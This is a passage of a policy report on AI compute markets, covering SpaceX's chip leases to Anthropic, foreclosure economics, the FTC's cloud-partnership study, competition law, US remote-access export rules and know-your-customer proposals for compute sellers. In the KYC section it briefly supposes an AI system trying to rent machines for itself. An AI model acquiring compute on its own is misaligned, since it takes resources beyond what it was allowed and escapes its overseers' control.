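SpaceX would still gain little from refusing Anthropic while Grok is weak. If the next tenant paid 5% less than the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay, SpaceX would lose $155 million a month. If it kept 50 cents of each dollar of new sales, it would need to sell $3.7 billion a year to Claude's former customers to make up the loss. That is about three times what its AI division earned in 2025 outside X's older advertising business. If the chips sat idle for even one month between tenants, SpaceX would lose another $3.1 billion.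 Most of Claude's customers would probably switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, so OpenAI and Google would get most of the benefit.

If the next tenant is also an AI lab, it can use the chips to serve the customers the first lab had to turn away. If it wins three-quarters of those customers, the strong seller's gain falls from $300 million to $75 million a month, and refusing the first lab is no longer profitable if the next tenant offers $900 million. Foreclosure therefore works better when the supplier uses the chips for its own model or rents them to a company in another business, such as drug research.

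The calculation leaves out the value of slowing a rival's research, which could be much larger than a few months of sales. A developer that expects the first company with a far more capable model to win most of the market might refuse to rent to a rival even when the monthly figures favor renting. But a supplier that drops one tenant to help its own model would frighten the others. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease for that purpose, Google would have reason to worry about its own lease with SpaceX.

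SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may have increased what it could gain if Claude's service got worse. Grok's general chatbot attracts few of Claude's users, but Cursor competes directly with Claude Code for programmers. If Claude Code became slower or more expensive, some programmers might move to Cursor.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

A supplier's incentives change again if it owns shares in the lab, as the hyperscalers do. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public figures collected in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

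Owning a stake in a rival lab gives the supplier a reason to protect it. In the example, the rival makes $500 million a month from the cluster after paying rent, if it has no other costs. A strong seller that owned 20% of the rival would lose $100 million of that profit by refusing to rent to it. If the next tenant would pay $900 million, the stake would reduce the seller's gain from refusing from $200 million to $100 million, and a 40% stake would eliminate it.

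Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so each percentage point of ownership was worth around $15 billion, nearly twice what Amazon had invested in total by January 2025. A supplier with a stake of even a few per cent would lose a great deal by crippling Anthropic.

The same stake gives the supplier a reason to put other labs at a disadvantage. Suppose a cloud company has no model of its own but owns 20% of a strong lab. If it refuses chips to a competing lab and 40% of the lost revenue moves to its partner, the partner makes $300 million a month and the cloud company's share is $60 million. This is more than the weak seller gained in the example but much less than the strong seller gained.

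Customers can own shares in suppliers too. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, so if it still holds those shares, it gets back a small part of the rent it pays.

### What the FTC staff found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, began a study of these partnerships in January 2024. It ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over documents under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC published the staff report in January 2025 with many confidential passages blacked out.

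Labs that took investment from a cloud company often promised to spend a large part of the money on that company's machines, which the staff called "circular spending". Suppose a supplier invests $4 billion, the lab spends all of it on the supplier's cloud, and the service costs the supplier $2.5 billion to provide. The supplier has bought $4 billion of shares for $2.5 billion, as long as it couldn't have sold the capacity to someone else.

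At least one cloud company said publicly that its investment and the lab's spending commitment were separate deals, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. Another noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines it was building for that partner or use them itself. SpaceX gave the SEC nearly the same reasons why it did not depend on Anthropic.

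Some of the cloud companies also gained a say in how labs released their models. At least one contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. The lab also couldn't offer its direct customers a substantially better model. These terms protect the cloud company's sales but remove one reason for customers to buy directly from the lab.

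The documents contain evidence that these partnerships affected the cloud companies' own models in two different ways. Executives at one company agreed that it made little sense to pay for generative AI development twice, once inside the company and once through the partner. The investment may therefore have removed a possible competitor without anyone refusing to supply anything. Another company described its partnership as a "bridge" for learning how to build frontier models until its own were good enough to compete. Once they are, the company has less reason to be generous to its partner.

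The FTC staff warned that a supplier might limit other labs' access to chips, that labs might find it hard to leave a supplier, and that suppliers received sensitive information. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law or harmed competition. They wrote that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market, which they had not gathered.

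Two of the agency's commissioners thought even those warnings went too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the study but objected to its section on possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman three days after he issued the statement, also wrote that the FTC must make sure big technology companies don't control AI developers to blunt a competitive threat.

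Ferguson's objection is a fair criticism of the predictions, but it doesn't weaken the documents, which are the best public evidence of how suppliers think about these deals. The documents are now old, though. OpenAI rented only from Microsoft for much of the period they cover, and it now has several suppliers. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed far more to its suppliers. The FTC listed commitments of at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google, and each minimum has since passed $100 billion.

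### Quieter ways to hurt a rival

A supplier can slow a rival without refusing to serve it, by delivering the newest chips to its own researchers first or fixing their broken machines before the rival's. Deliberate favoritism is hard to prove, because suppliers have to ration scarce chips somehow. One cloud company in the FTC study complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs and hoarding them. Another wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and wouldn't sign long contracts. Such a start-up would have trouble telling whether the supplier was protecting its partner or just preferred customers who committed for longer.

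A supplier can also use price to hurt a rival lab. Suppose a lab sells a unit of its model's output for $4 and spends $2 on rented chips and $1 on everything else, which leaves $1 of profit. Its supplier then raises the rent to $2.50 and cuts the price of its competing model to $3.50. The lab has to match that price, and its profit falls to zero. Economists call this a margin squeeze. The supplier's costs haven't changed, so it may still make money on both businesses.

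Bundling ties computing power to something else the supplier wants. A cloud company might offer a lab cheap computing if the lab also sells its models through the cloud company's marketplace, uses its chips or accepts its investment. The lab may be happy with each part of the deal, but a neocloud that only rents chips can't match the whole package. FTC staff couldn't tell whether labs could have obtained the computing power and the money without accepting the other terms.

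A lab's chip orders, which it may place more than a year ahead, also reveal a good deal about its plans. The size of an order lets a supplier estimate how fast the lab expects to grow. The delivery date and the way the lab wants the chips connected let the supplier guess when the next large training run will start, because such a run needs many chips in one place. The lab has to provide these details to place the order, so the supplier doesn't need access to the machines to make these inferences.

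One cloud company in the FTC study described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", and expected it to help the company design better chips, networks and data centres than a competitor. At least one cloud company could see how many customers used its partner's own service. Cloud companies that sell other developers' models through a marketplace learn even more, and at least one compared usage of its own models with usage of everyone else's when making business decisions.

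In at least one partnership, the cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. SpaceX had a similar purpose in its agreement with the maker of Cursor, a company it later bought. FTC staff had found that some of the companies they studied considered such a takeover possible.

A supplier can reduce the problem by separating the staff who handle customers' orders from the staff who plan its own models. This is harder when the same executives run both businesses. Someone at SpaceX has to divide Colossus II between Grok and Anthropic, and must know what each needs to do so. SpaceX's public summary of the Anthropic contract doesn't describe any such separation of staff.

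### What competition law can reach

Under American law, a rival has little recourse if a supplier refuses to deal with it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is generally free to choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, apparently to damage that rival. A developer that ends a profitable lease to hurt a tenant would run a greater legal risk than one that never rented to rivals. But the tenant would struggle to prove that motive if the contract allowed either side to leave on 90 days' notice and another tenant was ready to pay the same rent.

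EU law is tougher on margin squeezes, which courts can treat as an offence in themselves. But the ban applies only to dominant companies, and EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50%. Amazon, the largest cloud company, had 28% of the world market in the first quarter of 2026, while Microsoft had 21% and Google 14%, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. SpaceX would have a small share of a market that broad. But a regulator could define a narrower one, such as very large clusters of recent chips available within a few months, in which SpaceX would matter much more.

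The EU and Britain have passed laws that let regulators set rules for powerful technology companies without first proving an offence. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers.

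In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither service meets the law's usual numerical thresholds. Its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), lists high switching costs and the companies' long-standing lead among the reasons. It also describes their AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. On 30 November, CNA carried a Reuters report that the Commission was about to confirm the decision and would add new conditions, which the two sources declined to describe. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply.

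The DMA bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. If the rule applied to AWS, Amazon could not lawfully use what it learned from Anthropic's use of its cloud to plan competing models, at least for the European market. The rule wouldn't bind SpaceX, or Google's cloud, which the Commission left out of these investigations. Microsoft has complained about that omission, and its complaint is reasonable for AI, because Google sells more computing power to outsiders than any other developer of frontier models. The Commission is also studying whether the DMA's rules suit cloud services.

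Britain has moved more cautiously. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the agency consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance by Microsoft* reports that the CMA found AI had so far had a limited effect on cloud competition, but expected that to change as cloud companies and model developers worked more closely together.

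On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft instead of taking up the recommendation, as Tech Policy Press reported, and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. The two companies have since connected their data centres with rivals', starting with Google's, and stopped charging departing customers to move their data out, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. In October the agency asked for more and kept open the possibility of a formal cloud investigation.

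The CMA also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and must decide by 13 February 2027. *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that this status would let the CMA act on the terms for running Microsoft's programs in rival clouds. The CMA also plans to examine whether other AI developers can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

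These remedies would help an ordinary business more than a frontier lab. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a lab would pay $500,000 in transfer fees to move 10 million gigabytes, far more data than the weights of any one model take up. Anthropic's original rent at SpaceX comes to $500,000 about every 18 minutes. A rule on data fees doesn't provide the hundreds of thousands of chips a lab needs somewhere else if it wants to leave its supplier.

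To protect labs from foreclosure, a regulator would need different rules. It could require a supplier to deliver chips in the order customers booked them, or bar the supplier's model developers from seeing customers' orders. It would then have to check the supplier's allocation records, since a tenant sees only its own deliveries. But a developer that had to treat tenants and its own researchers equally might decide to rent out nothing, which would leave the tenants worse off.

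Competition authorities have already examined Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell compute and develop models. The FTC study came closest to addressing the problem of a supplier that competes with its customers, but it ended without any remedy. The British and European cloud inquiries concentrate on whether customers can switch suppliers. All of them began before SpaceX signed its first lease with Anthropic, and none covers SpaceX.

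### Do the new sellers loosen the hyperscalers' hold?

In 2026, SpaceX supplied Anthropic with a very large number of chips within weeks, which the hyperscalers could not easily have done. Anthropic can also leave SpaceX much sooner than it can leave Amazon or Google. A lab that could rent elsewhere is in a better position to negotiate its next contract with Amazon, even if it never moves any work.

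The new chips do less for competition because the hyperscalers are renting some of them. Google took a quarter of the GPUs in SpaceX's June contracts for its own AI products. Google's joint venture Crux AI gives labs another company to rent from, but its customers still depend on Google for chips. Neoclouds such as Nscale and Lambda are better for competition because they have no models of their own to favour, but they have to borrow heavily and find buildings before they can deliver.

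The new sellers also have a sharper conflict of interest than Amazon has with Anthropic. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, has built a campus for it and takes a share of Claude's sales on its cloud, so it would lose in several ways if Anthropic did badly. SpaceX gets only rent from its leases. As long as another tenant is waiting, Anthropic is safe as a SpaceX tenant mainly because Grok is too weak to win many of Anthropic's customers.

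For now, the new sellers probably do more to weaken the hyperscalers' market power than to harm the labs that rent from them. This could change if the rental income helps the sellers' models catch up with their tenants'. In the example, where the next tenant would pay $900 million, refusing to rent to a rival becomes profitable once the seller captures 13% of the revenue that rival loses. A seller with a weak model captures only 5%. One good model could raise that share to 13%, and a tenant with a 90-day exit clause would have little time to react. A lab that rents from a weaker rival should arrange its next supplier before the rival's model improves.

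## Who is allowed to rent

A seller may turn customers away to protect its own model, but it also has to refuse those a government doesn't want to have the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. Officials designed those controls for goods that cross a border, but a rented chip stays where it is while the customer sends in data and gets back a trained model. A company barred from buying a chip can therefore get most of the benefit by renting one.

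Renting out chips also leaves a government with more control than selling them does. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer at any time. The owner also knows how much computing each customer uses, because it bills them for it. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on Chinese companies using American clouds and proposed that sellers check their largest customers instead.

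### Restricted chips in data centres abroad

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia that US rules kept it from buying. The Wall Street Journal investigated the deal in 2025, and Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news article, gives the main facts. The contract covered 32 racks of GB200 chips and was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

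This appeared to be legal at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for AI chips then rose in China's neighbours, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

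BIS now takes a stricter view of those years. Since October 2023, its rules have restricted the export of chips to other countries if the chips are "for an entity" based in China. In November 2026 it declared that this wording had always covered cases where a Chinese company buys the chips indirectly or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. INF Tech's deal might fit either case. National Law Review's article ridicules the idea that the ban had existed unnoticed for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and a court may have to settle the matter.

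ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle, an arrangement that became public in 2024, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Безоблачно*. ServerNews describes such deals as involving chips inside the United States. Even BIS's newer reading of "for an entity" would not make the deal unlawful if the chips stayed in the country, because that reading concerns exports. Chinese companies have also used restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023, according to the same report.

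ByteDance and Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, also reportedly trained their Doubao and Qwen models in rented data centres in South-East Asia. Whether BIS would now consider that unlawful depends on who bought the chips and how much of each site the Chinese companies used. Chinese companies had less freedom to own chips than to rent them. Even before BIS issued new guidance in mid-2026, their overseas subsidiaries could not freely buy advanced chips, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

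The US government has also accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. It was unclear whether renting was legal, so the accusation alone doesn't establish an offence.

Oracle knew it was dealing with ByteDance, and the Indonesian operator knew its customer was Chinese. Better identity checks would not have stopped either deal, because no clear rule required the seller to refuse.

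The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, citing Deutsche Welle, reports that about three-quarters of this rented capacity is in South-East Asia.

### How a customer check works

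Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is and who owns it, before and during a sale. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, mainly to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government apply a version of them to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

Their duties would begin once a customer's total use reached a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations. The proposed starting threshold was the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 14 million hours for that, which would cost around $42 million at $3 an hour.

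Egan and Heim used the threshold, rather than a list of exemptions, to leave out most customers, and they left the use of finished models for a later scheme. They accepted that some smaller models are dangerous too, including specialised ones that could help design chemical weapons, but thought that checking everyone who trained a small model would produce too much information to be useful. They also left open whether a company should keep similar records on its own use of its chips.

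Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 5,000 H100s for six months. The seller first verifies the company's identity by collecting its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors' names, and checking them against government registers.

Next, the seller looks for the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim use, these are people who hold at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. If another company owns the customer, the seller has to find out who owns that company, and so on until it reaches people.

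The seller then considers the customer's location, which includes more than its registered address. A company registered in Singapore may have directors in another country or exchange large amounts of data with one. The IP addresses staff log in from are also evidence of location, but weak evidence, because traffic can pass through other countries.

The customer also has to say what it will use the chips for and whether it will sublet them. The seller can't easily verify these answers, but it can compare the stated use with the order. For example, a company that says it will use the chips to answer users' questions has less need for thousands of them joined into a single cluster than one training a large model.

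The size of the order determines whether the full check applies. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the threshold in just under four months, so this order needs the full check from the start. When a customer buys a little at a time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

The seller has to keep checking customers after the sale, because a new owner, a larger order or a different pattern of use could each change the result.

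Under Egan and Heim's proposal, sellers would report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs include money from an unclear source and a request for far more computing power than leading models need. Sellers would also have to refuse customers on the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods, unless the government had granted a licence. Making refusal mandatory would require a change to the export rules, which Egan and Heim also recommended. Sellers would keep records of both sales and refusals.

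The threshold has quickly become outdated. The computing power in Anthropic's first SpaceX lease, about 550,000 H100-equivalents, would pass it in roughly a day. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, though they noted that better training methods might justify lowering it.

### What American law requires

The United States has tried several ways of controlling rented chips, and only some of them have legal force.

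| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers; reports on some large training runs | A proposal; no final rule appears to have followed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences for chip exports worldwide, by tier of country; a control on model weights | Never enforced; BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 |
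| BIS policy statement, May 2025 | Training models for weapons or military intelligence | Guidance; the restrictions it interprets still apply |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power for BIS to regulate remote access itself | Passed the House in January 2026; not law |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips in foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

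The January 2024 proposal came closest to a general KYC duty. American cloud companies would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity and beneficial owners, whatever the size of the purchase, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks rested on a 2021 executive order by President Trump, and the reporting duty on one by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

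The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most countries could import. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and published a statement on the training of AI models (BIS, 2025). A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* explains that exporters might need a licence to supply a cloud company if they knew, or had reason to know, that the company would train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would serve weapons or military-intelligence purposes. This test did not cover ordinary commercial training. Exporters could also seldom know what a model would do before it was trained.

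BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. At Colossus 1's power per chip, 10 megawatts would run about 7,300 GPUs.

The Remote Access Security Act would address renting directly by letting BIS require licences for remote access, as it already does for exports. The government would first have to find that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

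Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

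### The November rule

BIS acted before the Senate did, with a new rule that controls the chips in a data centre according to who uses them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

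The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. If one GB200 does the work of two and a half H100s, INF Tech's chips would total more than seven times the limit.

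Egan and Heim would count the operations a customer has used, while BIS counts the chips a customer can use at once. A customer with 750 H100s would need a little over two years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold, so BIS's limit applies to much smaller customers. BIS's limit is also less than half the order size that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

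Chip suppliers must get records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that a supplier is presumed to know about a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. This gives Nvidia a reason to request customer information from a Malaysian data centre, which in turn has a reason to provide it.

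The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought chips for local businesses and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have until about 17 February 2027 to get one. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the company files a report with BIS, but systems that generate new content are not.

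BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates. In the first five countries, American companies can avoid this licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. But the remote-access control gives American companies no special treatment, so an American developer that built a data centre in Malaysia would still have to check its tenants.

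Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a control on data centres outside the United States. A Chinese company that rented chips in Memphis or Texas would apparently not be covered, although sanctions and the restrictions on military uses could still apply. This gap matters for SpaceX because all its known leases are for machines in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap, because BIS's power would no longer depend on an export.

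Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. A data centre operator challenging the rule could use this against BIS. BIS can reasonably defend much of the rule, since it has long controlled how foreign buyers use American goods. Its defence is weaker where the rule seems to require a licence for providing the computing service itself.

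### California, Europe, Britain and China

California's legislature passed a KYC duty in 2024 as part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It covered computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers. When a customer used enough computing to train one of the very large models covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, repeat the check before each later use on that scale, and keep the records for seven years.

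Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, but he didn't discuss the duties it placed on cluster operators. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers and places no KYC duty on those who rent machines to them.

The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but it puts the duty on the developer, who must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations. The company that rented out the chips has no duty under the Act to identify its customer. The EU's sanctions on Russia are closer to the American controls on renting, because in 2025 they banned European companies from supplying AI and high-performance computing services there. Britain has no know-your-customer law aimed at compute sellers.

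China has the broadest identity check. Its Cybersecurity Law has required many online services to establish users' real identities since 2017, and Chinese cloud companies ask customers to register under their real names. But the law is meant to help the authorities trace internet users, and it doesn't single out customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

### The sellers' own rules

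Companies that sell access to models tend to publish stricter rules about who may buy than companies that rent out machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both list the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. Under that rule, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can't buy access to Claude even if all its employees work in Singapore. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers for government identity documents before giving them access to its most advanced models.

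The published terms for raw compute mostly refer to the law. Amazon's cloud agreement requires customers to comply with export controls and sanctions, and to confirm that they and their owners are not on lists of restricted parties. It leaves customers responsible for how they use Amazon's services. SpaceX doesn't appear to have published general rules on who may rent. With only three known tenants, it can negotiate each contract separately.

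Model developers have more reason than sellers of raw compute to set strict limits. A customer can sign up online in minutes and use a model's answers to train a competing one, while renting raw compute gives no such access to the seller's technology. When Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, the customer must meet both Amazon's and Anthropic's terms, but Amazon holds the customer's account and is better placed to check it.

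Under its own rule, Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit and ABP Live, which relay CNBC's reporting. That threshold matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but is much looser than the November limit for a big site. A company with 100,000 GPUs could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and still buy from Nvidia, while BIS would require a licence at about 750 H100s.

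### Resellers, shell companies and divided orders

The company that owns the machines may know only the reseller, not the reseller's customers. A chip can pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a data centre and a neocloud before anyone uses it, and each company has to rely on the next one's checks. If three companies in a row each passed on accurate ownership information 90% of the time, the company at the top of the chain would receive accurate information about the final customer only 73% of the time. A reseller can also lose a sale by questioning a customer closely, while the company at the top of the chain may carry the legal risk.

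BIS tries to deal with this by covering access through intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies when a permitted customer trains models for a company from a restricted country, or provides models to one. A lab that rents a data centre in Singapore may therefore need to know who buys its model, and the data centre's operator may need to ask about those buyers as well as check the lab itself.

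Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can hide the real customer even without a reseller. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners would make these companies easier to identify. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, which made it much less useful for this purpose. A seller can still require customers to name their beneficial owners as a condition of the contract, but it has fewer records to check the answer against.

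A customer might also divide its computing among several sellers, so that each sees only a modest order. Banks had the same problem when customers broke up large cash deposits to avoid reports, and Congress made the practice a crime. The need to link thousands of chips limits how far a customer can split up a large training run, but smaller experiments and inference are easier to spread out. BIS adds up capacity across data centres that work as a single system, but that doesn't reveal purchases from unrelated sellers.

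Sellers could find such customers by comparing their lists, though competition law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without seeing the rest. This method fails if the customer uses a different shell company for each order. A government office that received ownership records from every seller would have a better chance of noticing that the shell companies are connected.

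### Privacy, cost and lost business

Customers may object to telling a cloud company their plans and their directors' home addresses. Egan and Heim reply that the check needs no access to the customer's code or data, and that banks routinely collect the ownership details.

That reply is less convincing when the seller also develops models. If Anthropic had to explain to SpaceX what it planned to train, it would be revealing its plans to a competitor. A better arrangement would let large customers give the sensitive details to a government office or an independent auditor, who would tell the seller only whether the rental may go ahead.

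Fully investigating every customer could be expensive. Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, according to Egan and Heim's paper, which proposes investigating only very large customers. If a full check cost $100,000, it would equal about five minutes of the rent Google pays SpaceX, or half a per cent of the yearly bill for 750 H100s at $3 an hour. It would be almost 90 times the rent for someone using eight GPUs for a weekend.

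Sellers may neglect the work even if it costs little. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

The strongest commercial objection is that refused customers will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim warned that a complete ban would make American companies lose market share and encourage China to rely on its own chips. The early evidence is that Chinese companies can't replace the lost capacity quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad. But in the longer run these companies have more reason to buy Chinese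 chips, so Egan and Heim's warning could still be right.

Some sellers lose more than others. SpaceX could probably find another tenant while chips are scarce. A South-East Asian operator that built its site for Chinese companies has fewer alternatives and may have borrowed against the rent those companies pay. Governments could lose too. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 17 November that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule.

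### A few large tenants or many small ones

SpaceX can easily identify tenants as large as Anthropic and Google, but it is harder to find out who uses its machines through them by sending requests to Claude or Gemini. The labs have to screen those users themselves, because only the labs hold their accounts.

A very large tenant is also hard to refuse. If a tenant as important as Anthropic is to SpaceX got a new owner and the seller had to repeat its check, the seller would have a strong financial reason to accept a doubtful explanation. Someone outside the seller should therefore review the decision.

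A seller with thousands of small customers loses little by refusing any one of them, but it knows very little about each. Many sign up online with an email address and a payment card. Few could train a frontier model, but a handful of chips is enough to run an openly published model for fraud or hacking. Egan and Heim suggest a light check for every cloud customer and a full check for those above their threshold. They add that sellers should make sure each order comes from a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent machines for itself.

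KYC is probably most useful for customers between these extremes, who rent hundreds or a few thousand chips. INF Tech was in this range. Its contract was large enough for someone to negotiate in person, but the company was little known outside China. In about 100 days at 40% of peak speed, its chips could have done as much computation as GPT-4's training required. A seller can afford to investigate a $100 million order thoroughly and can usually afford to lose it.

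## What a compute seller can see of its customers' work

A seller that has checked its customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer does with the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that sellers don't normally look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep the machines running or obey a legal order. But the seller also sends the bills, supplies the electricity and runs the network, and it can learn a lot from these without reading the customer's code or data.

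Heim and colleagues want governments to use this position by giving sellers four roles. As securers, sellers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they keep records of how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they check whether customers' statements about their work are true. As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

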